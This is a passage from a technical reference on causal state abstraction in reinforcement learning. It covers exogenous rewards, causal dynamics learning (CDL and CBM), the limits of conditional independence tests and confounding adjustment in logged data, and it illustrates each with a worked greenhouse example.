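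The method also requires solving the full model first, which is the work an abstraction should save. Schmidt and colleagues therefore applied conditions from small models to larger versions of the same problem. The larger models shrank to less than 20% of their original size. Some of the resulting policies were close to optimal, but others were as bad as possible.

### What the best policy can do without

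Bisimulation preserves the whole model, including the consequences of actions that a good agent would never take. In *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (2006), Li, Walsh and Littman ranked weaker standards below it. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* lists the resulting five types, which the table below orders from strictest to loosest.

| What merged states must agree on | Groups in the greenhouse |
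|---|---|
| Reward and next group, for every action | 4 |
| Long-run value of every action, under every policy | 4 |
| Long-run value of every action, if the agent acts optimally afterwards | 4 |
| Best action and its long-run value | 4 |
| Best action only | 2 |

We can drop the weather only under the loosest standard. The weather is a causal ancestor of the reward, but the best policy needs only the soil reading, because it waters after a dry day and not after a moist one, whether or not the sun is shining.

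However, Li, Walsh and Littman showed that an agent can settle on a suboptimal policy if it learns on states merged by best action alone. Two states may share a best action but differ greatly in value. Once they are merged, an action that leads to the more valuable state looks no better than one that leads to the other. This cannot happen with the weather in the greenhouse, because no action affects whether tomorrow is sunny.

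### Rewards that the agent cannot influence

Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, turned that observation into a general method. They call a part of the state exogenous if the agent's actions never affect it, directly or indirectly. Write x for the exogenous part and e for the rest, the endogenous part. The transition probabilities then factor as

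P(e′, x′ | e, x, a) = P(x′ | x) · P(e′ | e, x, a)

In terms of conditional independence, the next exogenous state is independent of the action and the endogenous state, given the current exogenous state. Dietterich and colleagues also assume that the reward is a sum of two terms, one of which depends on x alone. The best achievable value with h steps left then splits in the same way:

V(e, x; h) = V_exo(x; h) + V_end(e, x; h)

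The proof works backwards from the last step. At each step the agent picks the action with the highest expected total reward. The exogenous term is the same for every action, so it can be moved outside the maximum. Any policy that is optimal for the endogenous rewards is therefore optimal for the original problem.

In the greenhouse, the exogenous reward is 0.6W, the term split off in the previous section to show that a single decision doesn't need the weather. The split remains valid over many days because watering doesn't change the weather. With that term removed, soil moisture is the only state variable with a path to the mean endogenous reward. Even bisimulation, a strict standard, leaves just two groups of states when applied to this mean reward.

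Removing the exogenous reward also reduces noise. An agent can estimate a policy's value by averaging the total reward from N independent trials. By Chebyshev's inequality, the error exceeds ε with probability at most δ if N is at least the variance of that total divided by δε². On a typical day without watering, the variance of the greenhouse reward is 0.25. Subtracting 0.6W from the reward lowers the variance to 0.16, so the bound on N falls by 36%.

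The subtraction doesn't always help. If the exogenous and endogenous totals tend to offset each other, their sum can vary less than the endogenous total alone. Dietterich and colleagues show that the bound improves exactly when the variance of the exogenous total exceeds minus twice its covariance with the endogenous total. In their experiments, they found large speedups on some problems and none on others.

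### The traffic light

An agent often has to keep exogenous variables, even though it can discard exogenous rewards. For example, a car has to obey a traffic light that it can't influence. The light is therefore a good test for any rule that selects variables by what the agent can control.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, proposed such a rule, with three classes:

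- controllable variables, which the action affects directly or through other variables;
- action-relevant variables, which the action cannot affect but which influence a controllable variable;
- action-irrelevant variables, which are all the others.

The paper's abstraction keeps the controllable and action-relevant variables. In its example, a robot can open two doors, an obstacle may block one of them, and a clock hangs on the wall. The doors are controllable, the obstacle is action-relevant, and the clock is action-irrelevant.

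This division has the advantage of not depending on the reward. A robot that learned to open door A with a reward-ancestor abstraction may have dropped door B from its state representation, and would have to start again if its task changed to opening door B. Wang and colleagues' abstraction keeps both doors. However, it cannot support tasks whose reward depends on an action-irrelevant variable, such as opening door A only at 1 pm. Wang and colleagues assume such tasks are relatively uncommon.

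The traffic light casts doubt on that assumption. In *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out that the rule removes the light, so the car cannot follow traffic rules. Their revised method also learns the causes of the reward and keeps the reward's ancestors. It still learns a single model of how the variables affect each other and reuses it for every task, so a new task requires only a new model of the reward.

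| Division | What the agent keeps | The traffic light |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestors of the reward | every variable with a directed path to the reward | stays, because the penalty for crossing on red depends on it |
| Controllable, action-relevant and action-irrelevant | the controllable and action-relevant variables | goes, unless it influences something that the car can affect |
| Exogenous and endogenous | both parts of the state, without the exogenous reward | stays as an input, although the car cannot affect it |

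The exception in the second row can occur in busy traffic. Other cars stop for the light, and a stopped car ahead limits how far the agent's car can move, so the light becomes action-relevant. On an empty road the light is action-irrelevant, and the car would drive through on red.

The greenhouse has a milder version of the problem. If growth counts only as part of the reward, the weather influences nothing that the controller can affect, so the rule drops it. This does no harm with the present numbers, but it would in the variant from the previous section, where moist soil helped the plants only on sunny days.

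Later work on exogenous variables keeps them in the state and uses their independence to learn faster. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) uses the example of a shop that orders stock. Customer demand is exogenous, and together with the stock level and the order, it determines the next stock level and the reward. Once the shop observes a day's demand, it can therefore work out what any other order would have earned that day without trying it.

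*Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (Maran, Salaorni and Restelli, 2026) gives bounds on regret, the total reward an agent loses while learning compared with following the best policy from the start. In the leading terms of these bounds, only the number of exogenous states matters. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on this dependence in general, so the variables that the agent cannot control determine how long learning takes.

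### Treatment policies that use the whole history

Medical data often lack a convenient Markov state. A first course of chemotherapy may affect remission much later, through mechanisms that no recorded measurement captures. A dynamic treatment regime therefore has one rule per stage, and each rule may use the patient's entire history of measurements and treatments. The number of possible regimes grows very quickly with the length of that history.

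Zhang and Bareinboim (2020), in *Designing Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, use a known causal graph to shrink this set before learning begins. Their algorithm first removes unneeded observations with the same last-to-first pass used for influence diagrams. It then removes treatments that no longer have a directed path to the outcome. Zhang and Bareinboim also prove that each problem has a unique minimal set of policies.

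One of their examples has two treatments with a measurement in between. The rule for the second treatment may use both the first treatment and the measurement. If every variable is binary, there are 2 × 2⁴ = 32 deterministic regimes. The graph shows that the measurement gives no information about the outcome once both treatments are known, so the second rule can ignore it. After that, the second rule can ignore the first treatment too. The first treatment then has no path to the outcome, so only the choice of second treatment matters, which leaves two regimes.

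The graph also reduces how much the learner must estimate. In another example, doctors take a measurement before each of two treatments. Once the first treatment is set from outside, the second measurement is independent of the first. The learner can therefore pool patients with different first measurements to estimate how the first treatment affects the second measurement.

Without the graph, the bound on the regret over T patients grows roughly as √(|S₁| · |S₂| · |X₁| · T), where |S₁| and |S₂| are the numbers of possible values of the two measurements and |X₁| is the number of options for the first treatment. Using the graph removes the factor |S₁|, which makes the bound ten times smaller if the first measurement has 100 possible values. Both bounds assume that the expected outcome of each complete history is known.

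Zhang and Bareinboim tested the method on simulated decisions about lung cancer, in which a physician chooses whether to order a further test and then chooses between surgery and radiotherapy. Their algorithms approached the best policy faster than an earlier algorithm that did not use the graph. When the algorithms could also use two million simulated records with some variables hidden, one of the new algorithms found the best policy almost immediately. The earlier algorithm needed about 4,000 patients even with the same records.

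### When the smallest state is harder to learn from

In *From Causal Graphs to Markovian States*, Xu, Maasch and Gan (2026) show how to find which parts of a history form a Markov state when the causal graph is known and no hidden variable affects two observed ones. Arrows in the graph may skip several time steps. Their procedure works backwards from the last step. At each step it keeps the direct causes of the reward, the earlier causes of any variable that the next state needs, and any older variable that the next state still contains. They prove that the result is minimal, meaning that removing any variable would break the Markov property or change the best action in some environment with the same graph.

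They then gave a neural network either this minimal state or, as is common practice, all recent observations. The simulated environments had ten variables per time step, with effects up to five or ten steps later. In three of the four settings, the network learned a worse policy from the minimal state than from all recent observations.

This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that a good policy exists for the minimal state but not that a network will find it. Xu and colleagues observed that networks trained on the minimal state overfitted to early experience. They suggest that redundant variables carry statistical information that makes values easier to estimate from limited data.

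An alternative, multi-order state exposure, starts with the full window and learns which variables to switch off. It outperformed both the minimal state and the full window in all four settings. A version that never switches off the variables in the minimal state did better still. Without that protection, the method gradually discarded redundant variables but also some necessary ones.

Xu and colleagues also tried the unprotected version on two Atari games, for which no causal graph is available. They added it to R2D2, an established learning algorithm with a memory. The average score rose from 5,557 to 7,483 in Krull and from 12,435 to 15,640 in BattleZone. The BattleZone gain is uncertain because the higher score has a spread of about 5,400.

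## Learning the graph from experience with conditional independence tests

The methods described so far start from a given causal graph. Every d-separation in such a graph implies a conditional independence that should hold in the data, and Bareinboim and colleagues present these implied independences as a way to test a model that an engineer has designed. An agent without a graph can instead test for conditional independences in its own experience and infer from them which arrows exist.

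### Testing whether a variable changes the best action

An early method did without a graph. Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, asked whether an agent could ignore a variable and still act optimally. They call a set of variables policy-irrelevant in a state if a single action is best there whatever values those variables take. This is the loosest of the five standards in the previous section. Write Q*(s, a) for the long-run value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The variables are policy-irrelevant in s if some action a satisfies

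Q*(s′, a) ≥ Q*(s′, a′)

for every other action a′ and every state s′ that differs from s only in those variables.

An agent has only estimates of these values. A single run of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates them from experience, often finds one best action per state and leaves the other values inaccurate. If two actions are equally good, chance decides which one looks better, and the apparent winner may change with the value of an irrelevant variable. So Jong and Stone repeated the learning 25 times and used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired samples without assuming a bell-shaped distribution, to check whether any action was reliably worse than another. They gave each action the lowest significance level among its comparisons, and rejected the hypothesis that the variable was irrelevant if even the highest of these levels was below 0.05.

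Jong and Stone tried the method on Taxi, a simulated five-by-five grid in which a taxi collects a passenger and drives to a destination. While the passenger was waiting at one corner, the test showed that the destination was irrelevant for every position of the taxi. With the passenger on board, the destination was relevant everywhere except in four squares at the bottom, where driving north is best for all destinations. A rule-learning program then generalised from the states visited on 20 sample trips. It learned that the destination matters only once the passenger is on board, but it also learned a false rule that the taxi's north-south position does not matter in the rightmost column. They therefore gave the agent each simplification as an optional action, which the agent could learn to avoid where it did harm. On ten-by-ten maps, agents with these options learned much faster than agents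 without them.

The method needs a lot of experience, since each of the 25 runs took about 75,000 steps and the agent must solve a task many times before simplifying it. A second version needs less experience but more computation, because it builds a statistical model of the environment, draws many possible environments from that model and solves each one. Both versions are useful mainly when the agent will face similar tasks later. Their conclusions also depend on the reward, so a new reward requires new tests.

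### One test for each arrow

Causal Dynamics Learning, or CDL, tests how the environment changes and leaves the reward aside. Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2022 to obtain the division into controllable, action-relevant and action-irrelevant variables from experience. The possible arrows run from the action or a state variable at one time step to a state variable at the next. CDL decides whether each arrow exists with a single conditional independence test, which is enough under five assumptions:

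- The data satisfy the causal Markov condition and faithfulness.
- The agent observes the whole state, and the state has the Markov property.
- Every state variable affects its own next value.
- No variable affects another within the same time step or backwards in time.
- Given the current state and action, the next values of the state variables are independent of each other.

The causal Markov condition, used throughout this reference, is the rule that d-separation in the graph implies independence in the data. Faithfulness is the converse, that the data contain no conditional independences beyond those the graph implies. The shop from the first section violates faithfulness because the effects on its recorded profit cancel, so a test would miss the arrow from the order to profit.

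Write S_i for the current value of variable i, S_−i for the current values of all the other variables, A for the action and S′_j for the next value of variable j. The arrow from S_i to S′_j is absent if

S_i ⊥ S′_j | A, S_−i

and present otherwise. For the action, the test is A ⊥ S′_j | S.

Without time order, a dependence between two variables could come from an arrow in either direction or from a common cause, and a discovery algorithm generally has to try many conditioning sets to tell these apart. Time order rules out an arrow from S′_j back to S_i. It also fixes the conditioning set, because all the direct causes of S′_j belong to the current step. Any indirect path from S_i into S′_j must pass through another of these causes, so conditioning on the action and the other state variables blocks it. Any dependence that remains must come from a direct arrow from S_i to S′_j. Conversely,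 faithfulness ensures that such an arrow produces a dependence.

The assumptions also rule out a hidden common cause of S_i and S′_j, even though nobody can condition on a hidden variable. Suppose such a variable, Q, existed. By assumption, the previous value of S_i also affects S_i, so S_i is a collider between its own past and Q. Conditioning on the current state opens the path through that collider, so the previous value of S_i would help predict S′_j even with the whole current state known. This would contradict the Markov property.

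### Conditional mutual information

CDL measures dependence by conditional mutual information:

I(X; Y | Z) = E[ log ( P(Y | X, Z) / P(Y | Z) ) ]

This is the average gain in the log-probability assigned to the observed value of Y when X is used along with Z to predict it. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when X ⊥ Y | Z. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, the information in one toss of a fair coin.

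For the greenhouse, suppose a coin toss decides the watering and the log records the weather and the lamp before the decision and growth after it. We return to separate days, without soil that stays moist overnight. Soil moisture is then high half the time, so good growth has probability 0.8 on sunny days and 0.2 on dull ones. When the lamp indicates sun, the probability is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and when it does not, 0.26. Over all days it is 0.5, which leaves one full bit of uncertainty. The information in the lamp is therefore

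I(L; Y) = 1 + 0.26 log₂ 0.26 + 0.74 log₂ 0.74 = 0.17 bits

| Information about growth | Bits |
|---|---|
| Weather alone | 0.28 |
| Lamp alone | 0.17 |
| Lamp, given the weather | 0 |
| Weather, given the lamp | 0.10 |
| Watering, given the weather | 0.03 |

The conditional test keeps the weather and drops the lamp, which a learner that selected variables only by predictive value would keep. Adding the watering decision to the conditioning set, as CDL would, raises the weather's score slightly, to 0.11 bits, and leaves the lamp's at zero.

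Estimates from a finite log are almost never exactly zero, so the learner needs a cut-off. With binary variables, the standard procedure converts the estimate to natural logarithms and multiplies it by twice the number of days. When the test conditions on one variable, the result exceeds 5.99 in about 5% of large samples if the two variables being tested are independent given that one. After 100 days, the weather given the lamp should score about 14.5 plus noise, usually enough to detect the dependence. Watering, the only thing the agent controls, should score only about 4 plus noise given the weather, so the test would miss it more often than not.

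### A network with removable inputs

Most state variables in robotics are continuous, and the agent does not know the two probabilities in the formula, so CDL estimates them with neural networks. A direct implementation would need a separate network for every pair of variables, because each test leaves out a different input.

CDL instead uses one network per predicted variable. The network first turns the action and each current state variable into separate lists of 64 or 128 numbers, called features. It then combines the lists by taking the largest number in each position, and uses the result to predict a probability distribution for its variable's next value. To leave a variable out, CDL sets all its features to minus infinity, so they can never be the largest. The same network can therefore make predictions with all inputs or with any one missing.

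CDL trains its model to predict accurately in three situations: with every input, with one randomly chosen input missing, and with only the causes it has inferred so far. It holds back a tenth of the data to measure how much the prediction worsens without each input. If the log-probability falls by an average of at least ε, CDL draws an arrow from that input to the predicted variable. The values of ε during training included 0.01 and 0.02.

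CDL also influences which data it receives. In the manipulation experiments, a separate exploring agent earns the reward

r = tanh( τ · Σ_j log [ P̂(S′_j | S, A) / P̂(S′_j | inferred causes of S′_j) ] )

where P̂ is the network's estimate, τ is a scaling constant and tanh keeps the reward within bounds. The reward is high when the prediction from all inputs beats the prediction from the inferred causes alone, which usually means that the graph lacks an arrow. A more common choice is curiosity, which rewards any large prediction error. In the experiments, a curious agent kept moving a loose cube around, because its motion was hard to predict, and neglected contacts that would have revealed new dependences.

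### CDL's results in 2022

Wang and colleagues tested CDL in two simulated environments. The chemical environment has ten objects, each with a position and one of five colours. An action recolours one object, and the change then spreads to other objects along a hidden graph, which was a collider, a chain or a denser "full" graph. In the manipulation environment, a robot arm works at a table with a movable cube, a fixed cube, a cube that drifts at random and three markers that nothing can touch. The comparison method also learned a graph, by penalising the number of inputs used for each prediction.

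| Share of possible arrows classified correctly | CDL | Penalty on inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, collider | 100.0% | 99.4% |
| Chemical, chain | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Chemical, full | 99.1% | 97.7% |
| Manipulation | 90.2% | 84.4% |

The manipulation environment has 23 state variables and therefore 23 × 24 = 552 possible arrows, including those from the action. CDL's accuracy of 90.2% means that it got about 54 wrong. Nearly all of these were missing arrows, since 98% of the arrows CDL drew were real but it found only 61% of the real ones. The true graph therefore has about 135 arrows, so an empty graph would have scored about 75%. CDL mostly missed the effects of the fixed and drifting cubes on the arm, which occur only when the arm bumps into them.

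The exploration reward made a modest difference. With the same amount of data, choosing among the robot's skills at random gave a graph accuracy of 89.1%, and curiosity gave 88.9%.

These accuracies are also somewhat inflated. For both methods, Wang and colleagues tried a range of thresholds after training and kept the one that gave the closest match to the true graph. The comparison is fair because both methods were treated the same way, but an agent in an unknown environment couldn't choose its threshold like this because it wouldn't have the true graph.

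CDL's advantage over dense models, which predict every variable from all the others, appeared on unseen states. In the chemical environment, Wang and colleagues moved the objects far outside the training range and measured how accurately each model predicted their colours. Positions never affect colours there, so any loss of accuracy comes from a dependence that the model should not have learned. In the collider version, CDL predicted 97.3% of colours correctly both before and after the change. The accuracy of Neural Production Systems, an earlier method that lets each object depend on only one other at a time, fell from 88.0% to 35.7%. Dense models lost between 60% and 90% of their accuracy in some of the more complex settings. In one of its three manipulation runs, CDL wrongly kept an arrow from a marker, and its predictions became slightly less accurate when the markers moved to new places.

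Learning the graph brings no such benefit if every variable affects every other. Wang and colleagues tested CDL in a grid world with five objects that push and block one another, where the true graph is complete. CDL recovered the graph perfectly, so its model was dense.

### Causal Bisimulation Modeling

Causal Bisimulation Modeling (CBM), the 2024 follow-up by Wang and colleagues, keeps the causal ancestors of the reward. To find the reward's direct causes, it uses CDL's test to compare the reward prediction from all variables with the prediction with one variable left out.

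CBM also replaces CDL's explicit dynamics models, which output a prediction directly, with implicit ones. Explicit models tend to smooth over abrupt changes, such as when a gripper touches a block and the block starts to move. An implicit model gives a score to any proposed next value and predicts the value with the highest score. It learns to score the true next value above N randomly drawn alternatives.

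Scores are not probabilities, so CBM needs another way to estimate conditional mutual information. Let g be the score of a next value when the model uses all inputs, ψ the score when it lacks the variable under test, and φ the contribution of that variable. Starting from an earlier estimator by Sordoni and colleagues, CBM computes the average of

log [ (N + 1) e^φ(true) / ( e^φ(true) + N Σ_n w_n e^φ(n) ) ]

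where n runs over the alternatives. The weights w_n sum to 1 and favour alternatives that look plausible without the variable. If the variable adds nothing, φ is the same for all values, the fraction equals 1 and the estimate is zero.

Wang and colleagues found two reasons why the original estimator gave values that were too high. First, its separate network for φ was supposed to capture only the extra information, but it also learned to predict the next value from the other variables. CBM replaces this network with the difference φ = g − ψ. Second, ψ has a very sharp peak when changes are nearly deterministic, as when a block that nobody touches stays exactly where it is. Often none of the random alternatives falls near the peak, but their weights must still sum to 1, so the weight goes to implausible values. CBM penalises large scores and steep slopes during training, which flattens the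 peak.

| Accuracy | Explicit model | CBM's implicit model |
|---|---|---|
| Graph, block environment | 87.5% | 90.5% |
| Graph, tool-use environment | 82.6% | 85.5% |
| Variables kept or dropped, picking up a block | 53.2% | 95.7% |
| Variables kept or dropped, stacking blocks | 59.6% | 95.7% |
| Variables kept or dropped, three-stage tool task | 80.0% | 98.8% |

A three-point improvement in the graph thus led to a 19- to 42-point improvement in the choice of variables, probably because the choice follows whole paths. One false arrow into an ancestor of the reward brings in a useless variable and everything that affects it. Wang and colleagues made such errors easy to make by adding 40 distractors, half of them random combinations of the robot's own actions. They also supplied the true causes of the reward for this comparison, so the last three rows measure only the dynamics model.

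### Later methods

Newer methods keep the conditional independence test but relax the assumption that effects arrive exactly one step after their causes. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *D3HRL*, learn a separate graph for each possible delay. In one example from a simplified Minecraft, an action produces both wood and stone three steps later. The stock of wood persists from step to step, so wood four steps ago helps predict stone now, and the learned graph at first contains a false arrow from wood to stone. To remove such arrows, D3HRL takes every arrow to which it assigns a probability of at least 0.8 and computes the conditional mutual information between the supposed cause and the effect, given the effect's other direct causes and the supposed cause's own direct causes. Here the test conditions on the action, which removes the false arrow. *Delay-Empowered Causal Hierarchical Reinforcement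 Learning* (2026) also handles delayed effects and learns a probability for each arrow together with a function that predicts each variable from its causes.

Other papers extend the graph in the same direction as CBM. *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that existing methods, including CDL, do not fully account for how states and actions relate to rewards. *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws arrows between whole objects and lets the graph change at every time step. It finds the arrows either by learning which inputs to mask or by using conditional independence tests.

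### When the lamp copies the weather

All these tests can miss a cause when another variable duplicates it. Suppose an electrician repairs the greenhouse lamp so that it always matches the weather. Neither the lamp nor the weather then adds information about growth once the other is known. Both score zero, so the test drops them, although together they carry 0.28 bits of information about growth and the weather is one of its causes. Faithfulness fails because the independence of weather and growth given the lamp does not follow from the graph.

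Even if the lamp were an imperfect copy that matched the weather 99% of the time, the weather's score given the lamp would be 0.012 bits, which is below a threshold of 0.02. Wang and colleagues warn against states with redundant information, such as a robot's record of both its joint angles and the position of its hand, which the joint angles determine.

Jong and Stone noticed the same problem in their own tests. If a state contains two copies of an important variable, each copy looks irrelevant when tested without the other. They therefore test larger sets of variables when the smaller ones appear irrelevant, which shows that the pair matters. A learner could also drop one variable, repeat the tests and find that the other has become essential. This would keep the information, but the learner would be choosing arbitrarily between weather and lamp and might keep the spurious one.

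Exclusive-or effects cause the opposite problem. In the coin-matching contest from the second section, each coin provides one bit of information about the prize, but only when the other coin is known. CDL detects both coins because it conditions on all the other variables. A learner that starts with an empty set and adds one useful variable at a time finds neither coin. Testing every group of variables would handle both exclusive-or effects and copies, but 23 variables form more than eight million groups.

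### Effects within a step and hidden causes

CDL assumes that variables don't affect each other within a time step, but in the chemical environment from its own experiments they do. When an action recolours an object, the change spreads through the graph before the next observation. In the chain version, an object's new colour depends on its parent's new colour, which is not part of the earlier state. The parent's old colour has no influence, so the "true" graph for the experiment has no arrow from parent to child. CDL's 100% accuracy on the chain is therefore correct, but it doesn't mean that CDL discovered the chain. In the greenhouse, soil moisture and growth likewise both follow the watering on the same day, so the test would draw an arrow from watering to each of them and none from soil moisture to growth.

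Hidden variables can create false arrows. If the log omits the weather, the lamp scores 0.17 bits and CDL draws an arrow from the lamp to growth. The argument against hidden common causes does not apply here because it assumes that every variable affects its own next value, and the lamp does not. Yesterday's lamp reading adds nothing to the prediction of today's growth, so the data look perfectly Markov and show no sign of the omission.

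Recent work tends to assume that this problem does not arise. *CausalXRL* (2026) uses regression trees to estimate the effect of one feature on another, adjusting for other variables, and assumes that its pool of features includes all relevant state variables. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) states more generally that a learned model supports causal reasoning only if it has recordings of the variables that jointly drive its predictions and the utility, or can infer those variables from the recordings it has.

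### Rare events and contact

Conditional mutual information is an average over the data, so it depends on the policy that collected them. With randomised watering, the watering decision carries 0.030 bits about growth given the weather. In the operator's log, where watering mostly follows the sun, it carries only 0.020 bits. If the operator had watered on every sunny day and no other, watering would have matched the weather exactly and both arrows would have disappeared from the learned graph.

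Averaging also hides strong but rare effects. A collision that changes the outcome by a full bit but happens in only one step in 200 contributes just 0.005 bits to the average. The arrows missing from CDL's manipulation graph represent strong but rare effects like this.

Contact also raises the question of whether one fixed graph is a good description at all. In *Dynamic Sparsity*, Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2025) examined eight simulated control tasks with known, exact equations of motion. For each pair of variables, they computed the derivative of the next value of one with respect to the current value of the other. If an arrow is absent, this derivative must be zero in every state. In four of the tasks, no derivative between state variables was always zero. In the other four, between 5% and 19% were always zero. The action influenced every variable in every task, at least some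 of the time. However, many derivatives were zero some of the time. In a task where a robotic finger spins an object, more derivatives were zero while the object turned freely than while the finger pushed it.

These figures count any derivative above 10⁻¹², and CDL's threshold would ignore most influences that small. They also come from tasks with one or two connected bodies, where we should expect more interaction than among separate objects on a table. Even so, they weaken the case for a single sparse graph in robotics. CDL's designers noted that an object depends on the robot's hand only while the hand holds it, and that a graph for each situation could have fewer arrows. But they objected that a method that selects causes according to the current state may select the wrong ones in an unfamiliar state, as Neural Production Systems did when its accuracy fell to 35.7%.

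### No test works for every distribution

Even with complete data and no duplicates, testing conditional independence requires assumptions about the distribution when Z is continuous. Suppose a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time whenever X ⊥ Y | Z is true. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2018) proved that if Z is continuous and we assume nothing further about the distribution, the test also has at most a 5% chance of detecting any real dependence, whatever the sample size. It is then no better than ignoring the data and rejecting independence at random 5% of the time.

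Their proof starts with any X, Y and Z for which X and Y are dependent given Z. They write X and Z in binary, cut both off after a large number of digits, and append the digits of X to those of Z. The altered Z is almost identical to the original but now contains X, so X adds no information about Y once the altered Z is known. No test can distinguish samples from the two cases, so a test that usually detects the dependence in the original case must usually raise a false alarm in the altered one. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler example, in which the thirtieth decimal digit of Z is added to each of two independent noise variables. The two sums look strongly dependent and Z looks irrelevant, but the sums are independent given Z.

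The theorem does not apply to the greenhouse. If Z has only a few values, we can test independence separately for each value, here sunny and dull days, and combine the results. Shah and Peters also note that the problem disappears if the distribution of X given Z is known. A learning agent often knows this distribution when X is its own action, so it can draw substitute actions from it and check whether the real ones predict the next state any better. Tests for arrows from the action can therefore be reliable even with continuous states, but this does not help with arrows between state variables.

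For those, practitioners assume that the relationships are smooth enough to learn. Shah and Peters propose a test based on this assumption, the generalised covariance measure. It predicts X from Z and Y from Z by any suitable regression method, multiplies the two prediction errors for each observation and checks whether the average product differs from zero. The false alarm rate is approximately correct in large samples if the regressions improve fast enough. The main requirement is that the product of their mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the sample size. Many regression methods achieve this for reasonably smooth relationships. The test detects only dependences that make the average product non-zero. He and colleagues construct a case it misses, in which the correlation between X and Y given Z is positive for some values of Z and negative for others, so the average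 is zero.

Kernel-based tests are more flexible and can detect such patterns by comparing observations with similar values of Z. He and colleagues found that errors in the regressions cause these tests' frequent false alarms. If both regressions miss the same feature of Z, their errors are correlated and look like a dependence between X and Y. In one experiment with a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, the actual rate was 21% when the dependence being tested for involved the same components of Z as the regressions, and 10% when it involved different ones. Tuning the test to detect more dependences made false alarms more frequent when the regressions had little training data. More test data do not help if the regressions stay the same, because the cut-off shrinks as the sample grows but the regression errors do not shrink.

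CDL and CBM face a similar difficulty. They don't control the false alarm rate, and rely on their networks being accurate enough to keep errors below ε. If a network predicts worse without an input only because it was fitted less well for that case, the methods treat the gap as a dependence and add an arrow. Raising ε removes such arrows, but it also removes arrows for weak or rare effects, like those of watering and collisions.

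## Confounders in logged data: what to condition on, and what to leave out

A learning agent often has to start from records of somebody else's decisions. In the greenhouse these records are the operator's log, and we again treat each day as separate. Over 1,000 typical days the log contains:

| | Days | Days with good growth |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny, watered | 400 | 352 |
| Sunny, not watered | 100 | 72 |
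| Dull, watered | 100 | 28 |
| Dull, not watered | 400 | 48 |

The plants grew well on 380 of the 500 watered days and on 120 of the 500 other days, so growth averaged 0.52 higher on watered days (0.76 against 0.24). This is more than the 0.3 penalty for watering. A learner that only compares the two averages will therefore water every day and earn 0.28 a day, although it would earn 0.42 by never watering.

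Watering raises the probability of good growth by only 0.16. The other 0.36 of the observed difference comes from the weather, because 80% of watered days were sunny, compared with 20% of unwatered days, and sun adds 0.6 to the probability of good growth. A longer log would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

### The back-door criterion

A back-door path is a path between the action and the outcome that starts with an arrow into the action. The greenhouse has one, A ← W → Y. Such a path carries no effect of the action, but it can make action and outcome dependent. According to Pearl's back-door criterion, a set of recorded variables Z is enough to adjust for if

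1. no variable in Z is a direct or indirect effect of the action;
2. Z blocks every back-door path from the action to the outcome.

The effect of the action then follows from the log by the adjustment formula:

P(Y = y | do(A = a)) = Σ_z P(Y = y | A = a, Z = z) · P(Z = z)

An ordinary average over the watered days has the same form, except that its weights are P(Z = z | A = a). It gives sunny days a weight of 0.8 when it averages over watered days and 0.2 when it averages over the others. The adjustment formula uses 0.5 both times:

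P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.58

P(Y = 1 | do(A = 0)) = 0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.42

The difference is 0.16, as it should be. Soil moisture fails the first condition because watering affects it.

Inverse propensity weighting reaches the same result by dividing each day's contribution by the probability that the operator would act as he did in that weather. A watered dull day counts five times and a watered sunny day 1.25 times, so the estimate for watering is (352 × 1.25 + 28 × 5) / 1,000 = 0.58. With several decisions in a row, each recorded history is weighted by the product of its decisions' weights. Bareinboim and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and no hidden confounding, this method gives the same answer as dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last decision. In their two-stage treatment example, both methods give an expected outcome of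 0.6757.

Both methods need positivity, meaning that every action must sometimes occur at every value of Z. If the operator had watered on every sunny day, the log would contain no data on how plants grow on a sunny day without water. Even when positivity holds, rare combinations of action and Z make the estimate noisy. Here, the estimate for all the dull days is based on 28 good days out of 100.

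Adjusting for an imperfect measure of the confounder may not remove all the bias. Suppose the log omits the weather but includes the dashboard lamp, which matches the weather 90% of the time. When the lamp indicated sun, 97% of watered days were sunny, compared with 69% of unwatered days. This gap of 28 percentage points is the same when the lamp indicated dull weather. Adjusting for the lamp therefore leaves a bias of 0.6 × 0.28 = 0.17, and the estimated effect is 0.33. This is much closer to the truth than the unadjusted estimate of 0.52, but it exceeds the cost of watering, so the learner still waters.

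Under these numbers, the finished policy doesn't need the weather. The learner needed it only to find this out. A designer may therefore need historical records of a variable that the deployed controller will never measure. Deleting the weather column from the log because the best policy doesn't need it would bring back the 0.52.

### When a log can be confounded

According to Schulte and Poupart, as the first section explained, a log can be confounded when the learner could not itself execute the behaviour policy. Their proof rests on the direct causes of the action, which an agent learning online can always condition on. If the conditioning set X includes all of them, then

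P(Y | X, do(A = a)) = P(Y | X, A = a)

This follows from the back-door criterion when X contains no effects of the action. Every back-door path enters the action through one of the action's direct causes. That cause has an arrow pointing to the action, so it cannot be a collider on the path, and conditioning on it blocks the path.

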